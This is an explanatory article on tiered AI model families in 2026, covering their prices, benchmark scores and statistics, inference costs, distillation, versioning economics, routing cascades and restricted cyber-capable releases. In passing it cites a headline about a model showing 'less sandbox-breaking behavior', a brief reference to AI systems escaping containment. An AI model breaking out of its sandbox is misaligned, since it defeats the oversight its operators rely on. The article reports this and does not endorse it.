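# Tiered AI model families and the cyber, biology and agentic benchmarks used to describe them

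## What a tiered model family is

A tiered model family is a set of AI models from one generation that a developer sells together at different levels of capability, speed and price. The models are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text. They can now also write software, read charts and, with the right tools, work through long jobs on a computer. A family usually has a flagship (the most capable model), a cheaper middle tier, and a small tier for fast, inexpensive work.

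OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed a tiered family on 26 June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes GPT‑5.6 Sol as the flagship, GPT‑5.6 Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and GPT‑5.6 Luna as the fast and affordable model. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as the older GPT‑5.5 at half the price. Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Terra cost $2.50 and $15, and Luna cost $1 and $6.

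A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A million tokens of English come to roughly 750,000 words. Input is everything the customer sends, including documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model generates, which for most current models includes the working they write out before the answer. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would have cost 11 cents on Sol, 5.5 cents on Terra and 2.2 cents on Luna. These differences are small for a single request, but they grow with agentic tasks, such as fixing a program or operating a computer, which need many steps with tools. The software often sends the whole growing history back to the model at each step. OpenAI charges 90% less for input it has already stored from an earlier request, and on long jobs that discount can matter as much as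 the list price.

### Earlier families

Developers have sold language models in tiers for about as long as they have sold them. When OpenAI opened GPT‑3 to outside programmers in 2020, it offered four engines, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, named in alphabetical order from smallest to largest. Google announced Gemini in December 2023, and Wikipedia's *Gemini (language model)* lists its sizes as Ultra, Pro, Flash and Nano. Nano was small enough to run on a phone, and Google added Flash in 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 as three models, with Opus at the top, Sonnet in the middle and Haiku at the bottom.

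Google was still using the Flash and Flash‑Lite labels in July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). The two tiers no longer shared a version number, as the same launch included Gemini 3.6 Flash and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash‑Lite.

### The line-ups at the end of 2026

All three developers released new flagships within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic released first, on 9 November. Google opened its largest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and released its smallest, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, on 12 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). OpenAI released two models on 17 November, and Google filled the gap between its largest and smallest models the next day.

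The developers describe what these models are for in similar terms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable as the model for the hardest technical work, and the company advises most customers to start with Opus 5.5. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) assigns the toughest projects to Carbon and everyday work to Hydrogen, and its *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places Neon between them.

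Anthropic and Google publish the prices of Fable and Neon on those pages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's prices for those two models. Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (2026) gives the prices of Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Luna, both from September. TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, collected the rest.

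| Developer | Model | Work it is meant for | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT‑6.2 Astra | Hardest projects | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT‑6.2 Sol | Everyday work | $2 / $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT‑6 Luna | High-volume routine jobs | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hardest technical work | $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Most everyday coding and knowledge work | $4 / $20 |
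| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume, low-cost calls | $0.10 / $0.50 (prompts under 100,000 tokens) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Hardest long-running projects | $2 / $10 until 30 November 2026, then $4 / $20 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Complex work at high frequency | $3 / $15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Fast everyday tasks | $1.50 / $7.50 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have at least one more tier. TecAdmin mentions a GPT‑6.1 Terra, and Anthropic still offers Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's range therefore mixes versions 6, 6.1 and 6.2, so it fits less neatly the idea of a family as models of one generation. GPT‑5.6, whose three models came out on the same day under one number, fit that idea better than anything on sale at the end of the year.

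### Labels that moved

Sol's place in OpenAI's model family changed between June and November. In June OpenAI explained that the number in a name stood for the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna stood for "durable capability tiers" that could each advance at its own pace. On 3 September the company began rolling out GPT‑6 Astra, which replaced Sol as the flagship. GPT‑6 Sol followed on 22 September at $2 and $10, less than Terra had cost in June. By November OpenAI described Sol as its model "for everyday work", the same phrase it had used for Terra.

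Riley reported that OpenAI had halved the prices of Sol and Luna from their GPT‑5.6 versions. Compared with the June list prices, the cuts are much larger, at 60% for Sol's input and 90% for Luna's, so either OpenAI had already lowered the GPT‑5.6 prices over the summer or the comparison is imprecise. Flagship token prices rose from $5 and $30 in June to $10 and $50 in September, based on Newsroom America's report that GPT‑6.2 Astra's prices were 20% below those of GPT‑6 Astra.

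OpenAI kept its promise in a narrow sense, since the three names carried over into the next generation and advanced separately. But none of them kept its position relative to the best model OpenAI sells, which is what most buyers would take "tier" to mean.

Anthropic did much the same to Opus, its top label since Claude 3. On 9 June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 at double the price of Claude Opus 4.8, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) noted. Opus became the second tier, though in September Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1, then its most capable public model, on most work. "Opus-class", which described the frontier in 2024, now describes the sensible default.

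Google replaced all its tier names with the names of chemical elements, and an outsider could not guess their order. By atomic number the order is hydrogen, carbon, neon, argon, but Google ranks Hydrogen below Neon and Neon below Carbon in capability. Argon was the middle option for about seven weeks before Neon replaced it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Price did not reveal the order either, because an introductory rate made Carbon, the flagship, cheaper per token than the middle tier until the end of November. Google based its claim that Neon saves money on cost per task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses to finish a job. By Google's figures, Neon uses fewer tokens.

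A tier label is safe to use only with its generation number. Sol was a flagship in GPT‑5.6 but is a middle tier in GPT‑6.2, even though the newer Sol may well be the better model.

### Tiers, effort settings and access versions

Buyers have two further choices that look like tiers on a price list or a chart of scores.

One is reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. More effort usually raises the score, but it uses more output tokens and so costs more. GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol each have five settings, from low to max, and Neon has four. A customer who turns up the effort is still using the same model. Results can mislead when a developer quotes its best numbers from different settings. Google reports that Neon scores 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and that it costs 32% less per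 task than Carbon. The score comes from Neon's highest setting and the saving from its default one, so a customer cannot get both at once.

Comparisons across companies have the same weakness. Anthropic published a table that lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% and Carbon at 41.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark. Fable ran at extra-high effort and Carbon at medium, although Carbon also has a high setting. Anthropic labels both effort settings, but a reader who skims the table will attribute the whole gap to the models.

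Developers also offer options besides the choice of model and effort level. Anthropic runs Fable 5.2 up to two and a half times faster for twice the normal price. Opus 5.5 also has a fast mode, at $8 and $40, the same per-token rates as Fable 5.2 at normal speed. In OpenAI's "ultra mode" for GPT‑5.6, the model splits a job among several subagents, so a score from that mode measures their combined performance. In Antigravity, Google's programming software, Neon directs groups of Hydrogen subagents, so two tiers work on the same task.

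The other choice is an access version, which is the same model or a closely related one, offered to vetted users with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the clearest example. TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, at the same price, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology; only organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes and customers of its enterprise security product can use it. Google is offering "Gemini 4 Neon for cyber" to trusted defenders. GPT‑6 Cyber looks like OpenAI's equivalent, and Amazon's cloud service was offering it by December, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

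Mythos and Fable are on the same tier and differ in what they are permitted to do, not in ability. In Anthropic's table, the Fable 5.2 column shows 76.3% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, but a small label in the cell attributes the figure to Mythos 5.2. An ordinary Fable customer would not get that performance. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. In both cases, a customer who chose the flagship receives an answer from a lower tier. The Mythos figure is therefore useful for judging what the model could do in the wrong hands, but it does not describe what the public product does.

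### What stands behind a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Terminal‑Bench, which appears in nearly every announcement of 2026, gives a model tasks to complete through a computer's command line, and the score is the share it completes. Benchmarks have versions too, and scores from different versions are not comparable. OpenAI quoted Terminal‑Bench 2.1 in June, Anthropic quoted 4.0 in September and Google quoted 4.1 in November.

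During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits. The harness can affect the score more than the model's tier does. On a programming benchmark called SWE‑sweep, Google reports that Neon scored 12.8% in a simple public harness and 39.0% in the Antigravity harness.

Most of these scores are vendor-reported, meaning that the company that sells the model also ran the test. The fullest collection normally appears in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Google calls these reports "model cards", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines them as simple, structured overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated".

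The chapters on dangerous capabilities turn on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy demands stronger safeguards. Each company has its own names for them:

- OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, and the GPT‑6.2 card applies them to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023 (ASL‑2, ASL‑3 and so on), each a package of safeguards for models that reach a matching degree of capability.
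- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels.

The word "critical" is easy to misread because OpenAI uses it for the upper of its two grades, while Google applies it to every level on its list.

Thresholds do not match tiers either. In June OpenAI judged that GPT‑5.6 Sol, its flagship, did not cross the Critical level in cybersecurity. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to do so in September. By November, according to TecAdmin, OpenAI rated both GPT‑6.2 models Critical, including Sol, which was by then its everyday model.

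Finally, every benchmark score contains some luck, because the test holds only a sample of the questions that it might have held. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all such questions right, and the benchmark draws *n* of them at random. The score will scatter around *p*, and the typical size of that scatter, the standard error, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Averaging over *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root converts the result to the units of the score. For a model that scores 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of sample scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a range of about 72% to 88%.

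A comparison between two models is even less certain than a single score, because both scores have sampling error. With two independent samples of 100 questions and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points, so a gap needs to reach about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If both models answer the same questions, an analyst can usually get a more precise estimate by comparing them question by question, but this requires item-level results, which developers rarely publish. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

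In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on Terminal‑Bench‑Science 0.1, a test of scientific research tasks. Both have the same underlying model. The safeguards on Fable might account for the 0.7-point difference, or it might be due to chance. Telling a gap that small from chance on independent samples would take nearly 30,000 questions for each model, and agentic benchmarks commonly have a few hundred tasks at most.

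Repeated runs help only partly. OpenAI ran each model five times on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, which reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers to a given task but not the uncertainty from having few tasks. The standard error formula also fails for scores near 0% or 100%, where many safety results lie. If a model fails none of 100 safety tests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass all 100 about one time in twenty.

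## Why developers sell several models at once

Developers say little about why they split a generation into tiers. When OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 in June, it explained the split in one sentence, saying that the family gave customers clearer choices between intelligence, speed and cost. Engineers understand the cost and speed reasons fairly well. Most accounts of the commercial reasons are inferred, because developers rarely disclose what a model costs to run or how sales divide between tiers.

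### Running cost and speed

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, and a model with 70 billion needs about 140 billion.

Many models avoid part of this work with a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, meaning those used for that token. Suppose a model has 20 billion parameters that every token uses and 320 billion more in experts, of which one in sixteen is active at a time. Each token then uses 20 + 320/16 = 40 billion parameters, which takes 80 billion operations instead of the 680 billion needed to use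 every parameter.

The chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, but one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, put the two costs together for the research organisation Epoch. In the simplest case, a model without experts running on a single chip, the formulas are:

time per token = max( *pN* / *B*, 2*Nb* / *C* )

chip time per token for each request = max( *pN* / (*bB*), 2*N* / *C* )

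Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *B* the bytes the chip can read per second, *C* the operations it can do per second, and *b* the number of requests in the batch. The first term in each bracket is the time for fetching and the second is the time for arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so only the slower one counts. All four terms are proportional to *N*, so a smaller model is cheaper and faster on the same chip.

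The two terms are equal when *b* = *pC* / (2*B*), or about 300 requests on Nvidia's H100 chip with 16-bit parameters. In a smaller batch, each request accounts for a larger share of the parameter fetching. A larger batch takes longer without lowering the cost per request. A model with little traffic can therefore be expensive to run for its size, which gives developers a reason to stop at three or four tiers. Dividing a model into experts also saves less than the operation count suggests, because the requests in a large batch together use nearly every expert, and the chips must still read nearly all the parameters.

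Large models run on many chips at once, which have to exchange partial results. Accounting for this delay, Erdil derived a rule of thumb that the shortest time between tokens grows with the square root of a model's size. The rule fits published measurements well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had minimum times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. In 2024 the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, compared with the 135 that the rule predicts from the 8B model's speed.

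Llama 3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but in that comparison it cost only 4.5 times as much, at 90 cents per million tokens against 20 cents. Price is therefore a poor guide to the size of a closed model. In June, OpenAI called Sol, Terra and Luna "three model sizes" without giving parameter counts. A Sol token cost five times as much as a Luna token, which is consistent with Sol being considerably larger but does not show how much larger.

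Hardware can also reverse the usual order of speed, letting a flagship on special hardware run faster than a fairly modest model on ordinary chips. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to run Sol at up to 750 tokens per second on machines from Cerebras, a maker of very large chips. Erdil calculates a maximum of 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on H100s.

### Distillation

A developer that has trained a flagship can use it to train the smaller models as well. In distillation, the large model acts as a teacher and the small one as a student. The developer runs a great deal of text through the teacher, which assigns a probability at each position to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne. The student makes its own prediction at the same position, and training adjusts the student's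 parameters to reduce the mismatch. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy,

−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for token *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. For a given teacher, the sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree.

Ordinary text would have shown the student only that somebody wrote "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, so the student can learn more from each example. After repeating this over billions of positions, the developer has a cheap model that has learned some of the flagship's behaviour.

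A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's finished answers. Anyone who can buy access to a model, including a competitor, can attempt this. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for training another model on Claude's outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Google's technical reports from 2023 and 2024 describe Gemini Nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash as distilled from larger Gemini models. The documentation for the 2026 families is thinner. OpenAI's June announcement does not explain how Terra or Luna was trained, and Google's launch page for Neon does not explain how Neon was trained. There is some circumstantial evidence that Hydrogen, which came out two days after Carbon's public release, was distilled. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) reported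 that, by Google's figures, Hydrogen scored 57% on Terminal‑Bench 4.1, against 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Distillation from a strong teacher could account for much of that jump, but so could better data or longer training.

### Sorting buyers by what they will pay

Running costs explain why a small model is cheap to offer, but they do not fully explain why developers sell several fixed versions. An older economic theory helps explain this. In *Monopoly and Product Quality*, Mussa and Rosen (1978) worked out how a monopolist should set qualities and prices when it cannot tell which buyers care most about quality. The seller offers several versions, and buyers sort themselves by what they choose. Shapiro and Varian applied the idea to software and other information goods in *Information Rules* (1998) and called it versioning.

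Suppose running costs are zero, and a law firm would pay up to 10 cents for a flagship's answer and 3 cents for a small model's answer, while a call centre would pay up to 3 cents and 2 cents. A developer with only the flagship does best to charge 10 cents and lose the call centre. If it adds the small model at 2 cents, the call centre buys it. But the law firm would also come out 1 cent ahead by switching to the small model, so the developer has to cut the flagship's price to 9 cents. It then earns 11 cents in total instead of 10.

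Now suppose the small model improves, so that the law firm values its answer at 6 cents and the call centre at 2.5 cents. The small model sells for 2.5 cents, so the law firm would gain 3.5 cents by switching to it. The developer can then charge at most 6.5 cents for the flagship, and its total revenue falls to 9 cents, less than it would earn with the worse small model. Mussa and Rosen's best-known result is that a monopolist gives full quality to the buyers who value it most and holds quality down for everybody else, so that it can charge more for the top product.

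AI developers do not seem to be deliberately weakening their cheaper models to protect the price of their best ones, at least not in late 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6.2 Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about one-fifth of the cost. A monopolist trying to protect Astra's price would not sell a model like that. Competition is the most likely reason, since customers could switch to Opus or Neon if they found that Sol had been deliberately weakened.

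The theory also assumes that all buyers rank the versions in the same order. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) relaxes this assumption and illustrates the result with two OpenAI models, GPT‑4o and o3. If financial institutions with large budgets preferred GPT‑4o, OpenAI would do best to charge more for it than for o3. The paper's simulations support the textbook account when buyers mostly agree on which version is better. Buyers of tiered models probably agree only in part, because a small model's speed is an advantage to some of them whatever the price.

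*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) describes how developers create several versions of a single model by selling it at different speeds. Priority customers pay a premium for dedicated capacity, standard customers get whatever speed is available after priority customers are served, and flex and batch customers use leftover capacity at about half the normal price. In the theory set out in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), impatient buyers choose fast hardware and patient buyers choose cheap hardware, so their choices reveal who is in a hurry. This is an especially clear example of self-selection because the model is the same at every price. The price differences also partly reflect costs, since batch work uses machines that would otherwise be idle.

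Subscription plans are a cruder way to sort customers. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, Plus subscribers could use GPT‑6 Astra in OpenAI's work and coding products, but only certain Pro, Business and Enterprise users could use the version in the main chat product.

A proper test of the theory would need a developer's own sales by tier, broken down by type of customer. The nearest public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and grouped open-weight models, which anyone can download, into small (under 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Usage of the medium models rose sharply, while the small ones lost share.

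*The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, disputes the idea that small models are in decline. OpenRouter's data omit small models that companies run on their own computers. The size groups also combine models from unrelated developers, so they do not show how buyers choose between a flagship and other models in the same family. The surge in medium models is therefore weak evidence that a middle tier is profitable. OpenAI reports anecdotally that many of its employees use GPT‑6.2 Sol by default for technical and other work. They presumably do not pay list prices, so they may favour the middle tier for a reason other than price, perhaps its speed.

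### Routing and cascades

A customer can use different tiers for different requests. Software can pick a model for each request, which is called routing, or try a cheap model first and pass the request to a higher tier if the answer fails a check, which is called a cascade.

Take a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens at GPT‑5.6 prices. Sol costs $0.025 and Luna costs $0.005. Suppose that Luna succeeds 80% of the time, that Sol always succeeds, and that checking Luna's answer is free and perfect. Every request pays for Luna and one in five also pays for Sol:

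$0.005 + 0.2 × $0.025 = $0.010.

The cascade costs 60% less than sending everything to Sol. It breaks even when Luna succeeds 20% of the time, which is Luna's price divided by Sol's. The same rule works for other pairs if both models use the same number of tokens. The break-even point is 25% for GPT‑6.2 Sol and Astra. For Hydrogen and Carbon, it was 75% under Carbon's introductory price and fell to 37.5% when that offer ended.

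It is optimistic to assume that checking is free and perfect. If the checker is another model, it has to read about 2,500 tokens (the request and Luna's answer) and write a verdict of perhaps 100. Even if its verdicts are always right, its fee changes the result considerably.

| Checker | Cost of each check | Average cost at 80% success | Luna's break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0.0100 | 20% |
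| Luna | $0.0031 | $0.0131 | 32% |
| Terra | $0.00775 | $0.01775 | 51% |
| Sol | $0.0155 | $0.0255 | 82% |

With Sol as the checker, the cascade costs slightly more than using Sol from the start.

The checker's mistakes can matter more than its fee. Suppose a free check rejects one in ten of Luna's correct answers and accepts one in four of its wrong ones. Sol then receives 23% of requests, and the average cost is still only about $0.011. But 5% of all requests get a wrong answer when Sol would have given a correct one. The cascade saves about 1.4 cents per request, so Sol alone is cheaper if a wrong answer costs the business more than about 28 cents. Cascades are therefore much better suited to work such as programming, where automatic tests can catch many errors at almost no cost, than to legal advice.

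A router avoids the wasted first attempt, but it has to predict the outcome. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) presents a router that uses a small model's initial reading of a task to estimate whether each candidate model will succeed and how many tokens it will use. The prices used in such a calculation can go out of date quickly. The paper's appendix reports that the rate for one open model, deepseek‑v4‑flash, roughly doubled before the researchers had finished collecting data. Prices also differed between providers on OpenRouter, which charged from $0.17 to $0.60 per million output tokens for another open model, gpt‑oss‑120b.

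Developers now build this division of labour into their own products. Google's Orchestrator has Carbon plan a project while Hydrogen carries out and tests the work. According to Google's figures in Kumari's report, the combination came close to Carbon's success rate on Terminal‑Bench 4.0, used 24% less of the customer's quota and finished 19% faster. This saving is much smaller than the 60% in the simple example, although quota is not the same as dollars. Anthropic recommends the opposite arrangement, with the cheaper model in charge. It advises customers to start a task with Opus 5.5 and bring in Fable 5.2 as an "advisor" for the difficult parts, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

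Both arrangements give a developer a commercial reason to sell the whole range, because a customer who mixes tiers can then buy them all from one company. No developer quoted here gives this reason, but it is easy to infer from the products.

### Holding back the flagship

Offering several models helps developers sell more to more customers, but developers sometimes also limit who can use their best models, citing risk. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT‑2 for fear of misuse and released the model in stages. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted flagship models in some way.

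In April, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, to help them harden their software against AI cyberattacks. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* describes this effort, called Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that in June the company split the next version into Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for a small group of partners only. The split let Anthropic sell the flagship widely while holding back only its most sensitive uses.

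OpenAI limited GPT‑5.6 later that month for a different reason. The US government, which had seen the company's plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, asked for a preview with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who was taking part. The restriction applied to the whole generation, including Terra and Luna, and not just to Sol, its most capable model. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave 9 July as the general release date.

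In August OpenAI set up two levels of vetted access for security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Daybreak Blue removes some of Sol's automatic screening for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security tasks. OpenAI kept this approach after its models reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Ordinary subscribers can use GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol, but safeguards restrict some high-risk cybersecurity requests. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* adds that OpenAI plans to support approved defensive research through Daybreak.

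Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for vetted partners only and did not open it to developers until 13 October. It did the same with Carbon on 28 October, starting with a group of cyber defenders. The partners belong to Google's Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 members and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores* lists conditions including background checks and a record of each employee's use. Google said it would use the delay to gather feedback and refine its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

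According to these dates, Argon, Carbon and the GPT‑5.6 family each spent 13 days in restricted release, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Two weeks is enough time to adjust a filter or fix some urgent flaws, but not enough for a hospital network or a power company to replace old software.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, and that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1. This is a partner's endorsement, not a controlled comparison, but Mozilla is in a good position to know. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, could not use frontier models while responding to an attack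 on their own systems. He considered Daybreak Blue a remedy.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about the June preview, though it complied because it saw the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release. It said that government control over access should not "become the long-term default", because such control kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI loses sales while a model is restricted, but that does not make its argument wrong. The company objects to the government deciding who gets access rather than to restrictions in general, since a few weeks later it was vetting customers for Daybreak itself.

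A sceptic could explain much of this without appealing to safety. A company short of computing capacity has good reason to start with a few customers, and describing a model as too dangerous for the public brings a lot of free publicity. Limited access also gives competitors fewer outputs to use in training their own models.

The capacity explanation has some support. OpenAI limited the fast Cerebras version of Sol to selected customers while it expanded capacity. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, so it may have been expensive to run. When Fable 5 launched, Claude subscribers could use it without spending usage credits only until 22 June, which looks like rationing. But Google launched Carbon at half its regular price, which a company short of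 machines would be unlikely to do.

The safety explanation is also incomplete. Google held Carbon back for 13 days but released Neon, the cheaper model, to developers and paying subscribers on the day it was announced. Yet the cyber version of Neon scored 90.5% on SEC‑bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in real software, while Carbon scored 88.2%. Google limited that cyber version to vetted defenders and gave the public version safeguards that were comparable to Carbon's but blocked far fewer legitimate requests. Google may have trusted those safeguards more after Carbon's trial period.

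## How far apart the tiers are in score and price

In November 2026, OpenAI's flagship scored five points higher than its everyday model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Anthropic's flagship scored six points higher than its second-tier model. The differences in cost were far larger, and much of that difference doesn't show up in list prices. To judge the gaps in score and cost, a reader needs to know how Artificial Analysis builds its index and what it counts as the cost of a task.

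### How the index works

Artificial Analysis runs each model through nine tests and takes a weighted average, in which four categories count for a quarter each.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA‑Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench‑AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal‑Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal‑Bench‑Science (15%), CritPt v2 hard subset (10%) |
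| General | AA‑Omniscience (15%), HLE‑Diamond (10%) |

Eight of these tests produce percentages. AA‑Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks, produces a chess-style Elo rating, mostly from comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two models' work. The judges are language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which should limit favouritism towards any one company. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a fraction with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. When version 5 of the index came out in October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812, which converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to its total.

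Half of the index comes from the two coding tests and the two science tests, which have only 40 to 132 tasks each. For a model that scores about 60% on all four, they add a combined standard error of up to 1.5 index points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because every model gets the same tasks. Even so, a one-point lead is little evidence that one model is better, though a lead of five or six points is probably real.

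### Why scores from different versions do not mix

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index at its release on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Later that month, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index, and the model scored 53. On version 5 it scored 49, ten points below Gemini 4 Carbon in Tom's Hardware's comparison. Its score fell because the tests became harder. The best scores also fell in January, from 73 to 50 or below, when version 4.0 arrived, as VentureBeat reported.

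A new version also changes the distances between models, so subtracting a constant does not solve the problem. GPT‑5.6 Sol was 1 point behind Claude Fable 5 in July and 3 points behind on version 4.3. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Part of the reason is that the company removes questions that have become too easy. CritPt v2 contains 70 research-level physics questions, but the index uses only 40, after dropping 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. Suppose one model solves 56 of the 70 (80%) and another solves 49 (70%). If both solve all 30 easy questions, the first solves 26 of the remaining 40 (65%) and the second solves 19 (47.5%). The gap grows from 10 points to 17.5, although neither model has changed.

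Even small revisions to the grading can change a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed that when it replaced in August the models that grade some of the answers, most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### The gaps within each family

Artificial Analysis tested the three GPT‑5.6 models together on version 4.1, with early access from OpenAI, so their results are easy to compare. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives Sol 59 points, Terra 55 and Luna 51, all at maximum effort. The average task cost $1.04 on Sol, $0.55 on Terra and $0.21 on Luna. Sol scored eight points higher than Luna and cost about five times as much per task, the same ratio as their token prices.

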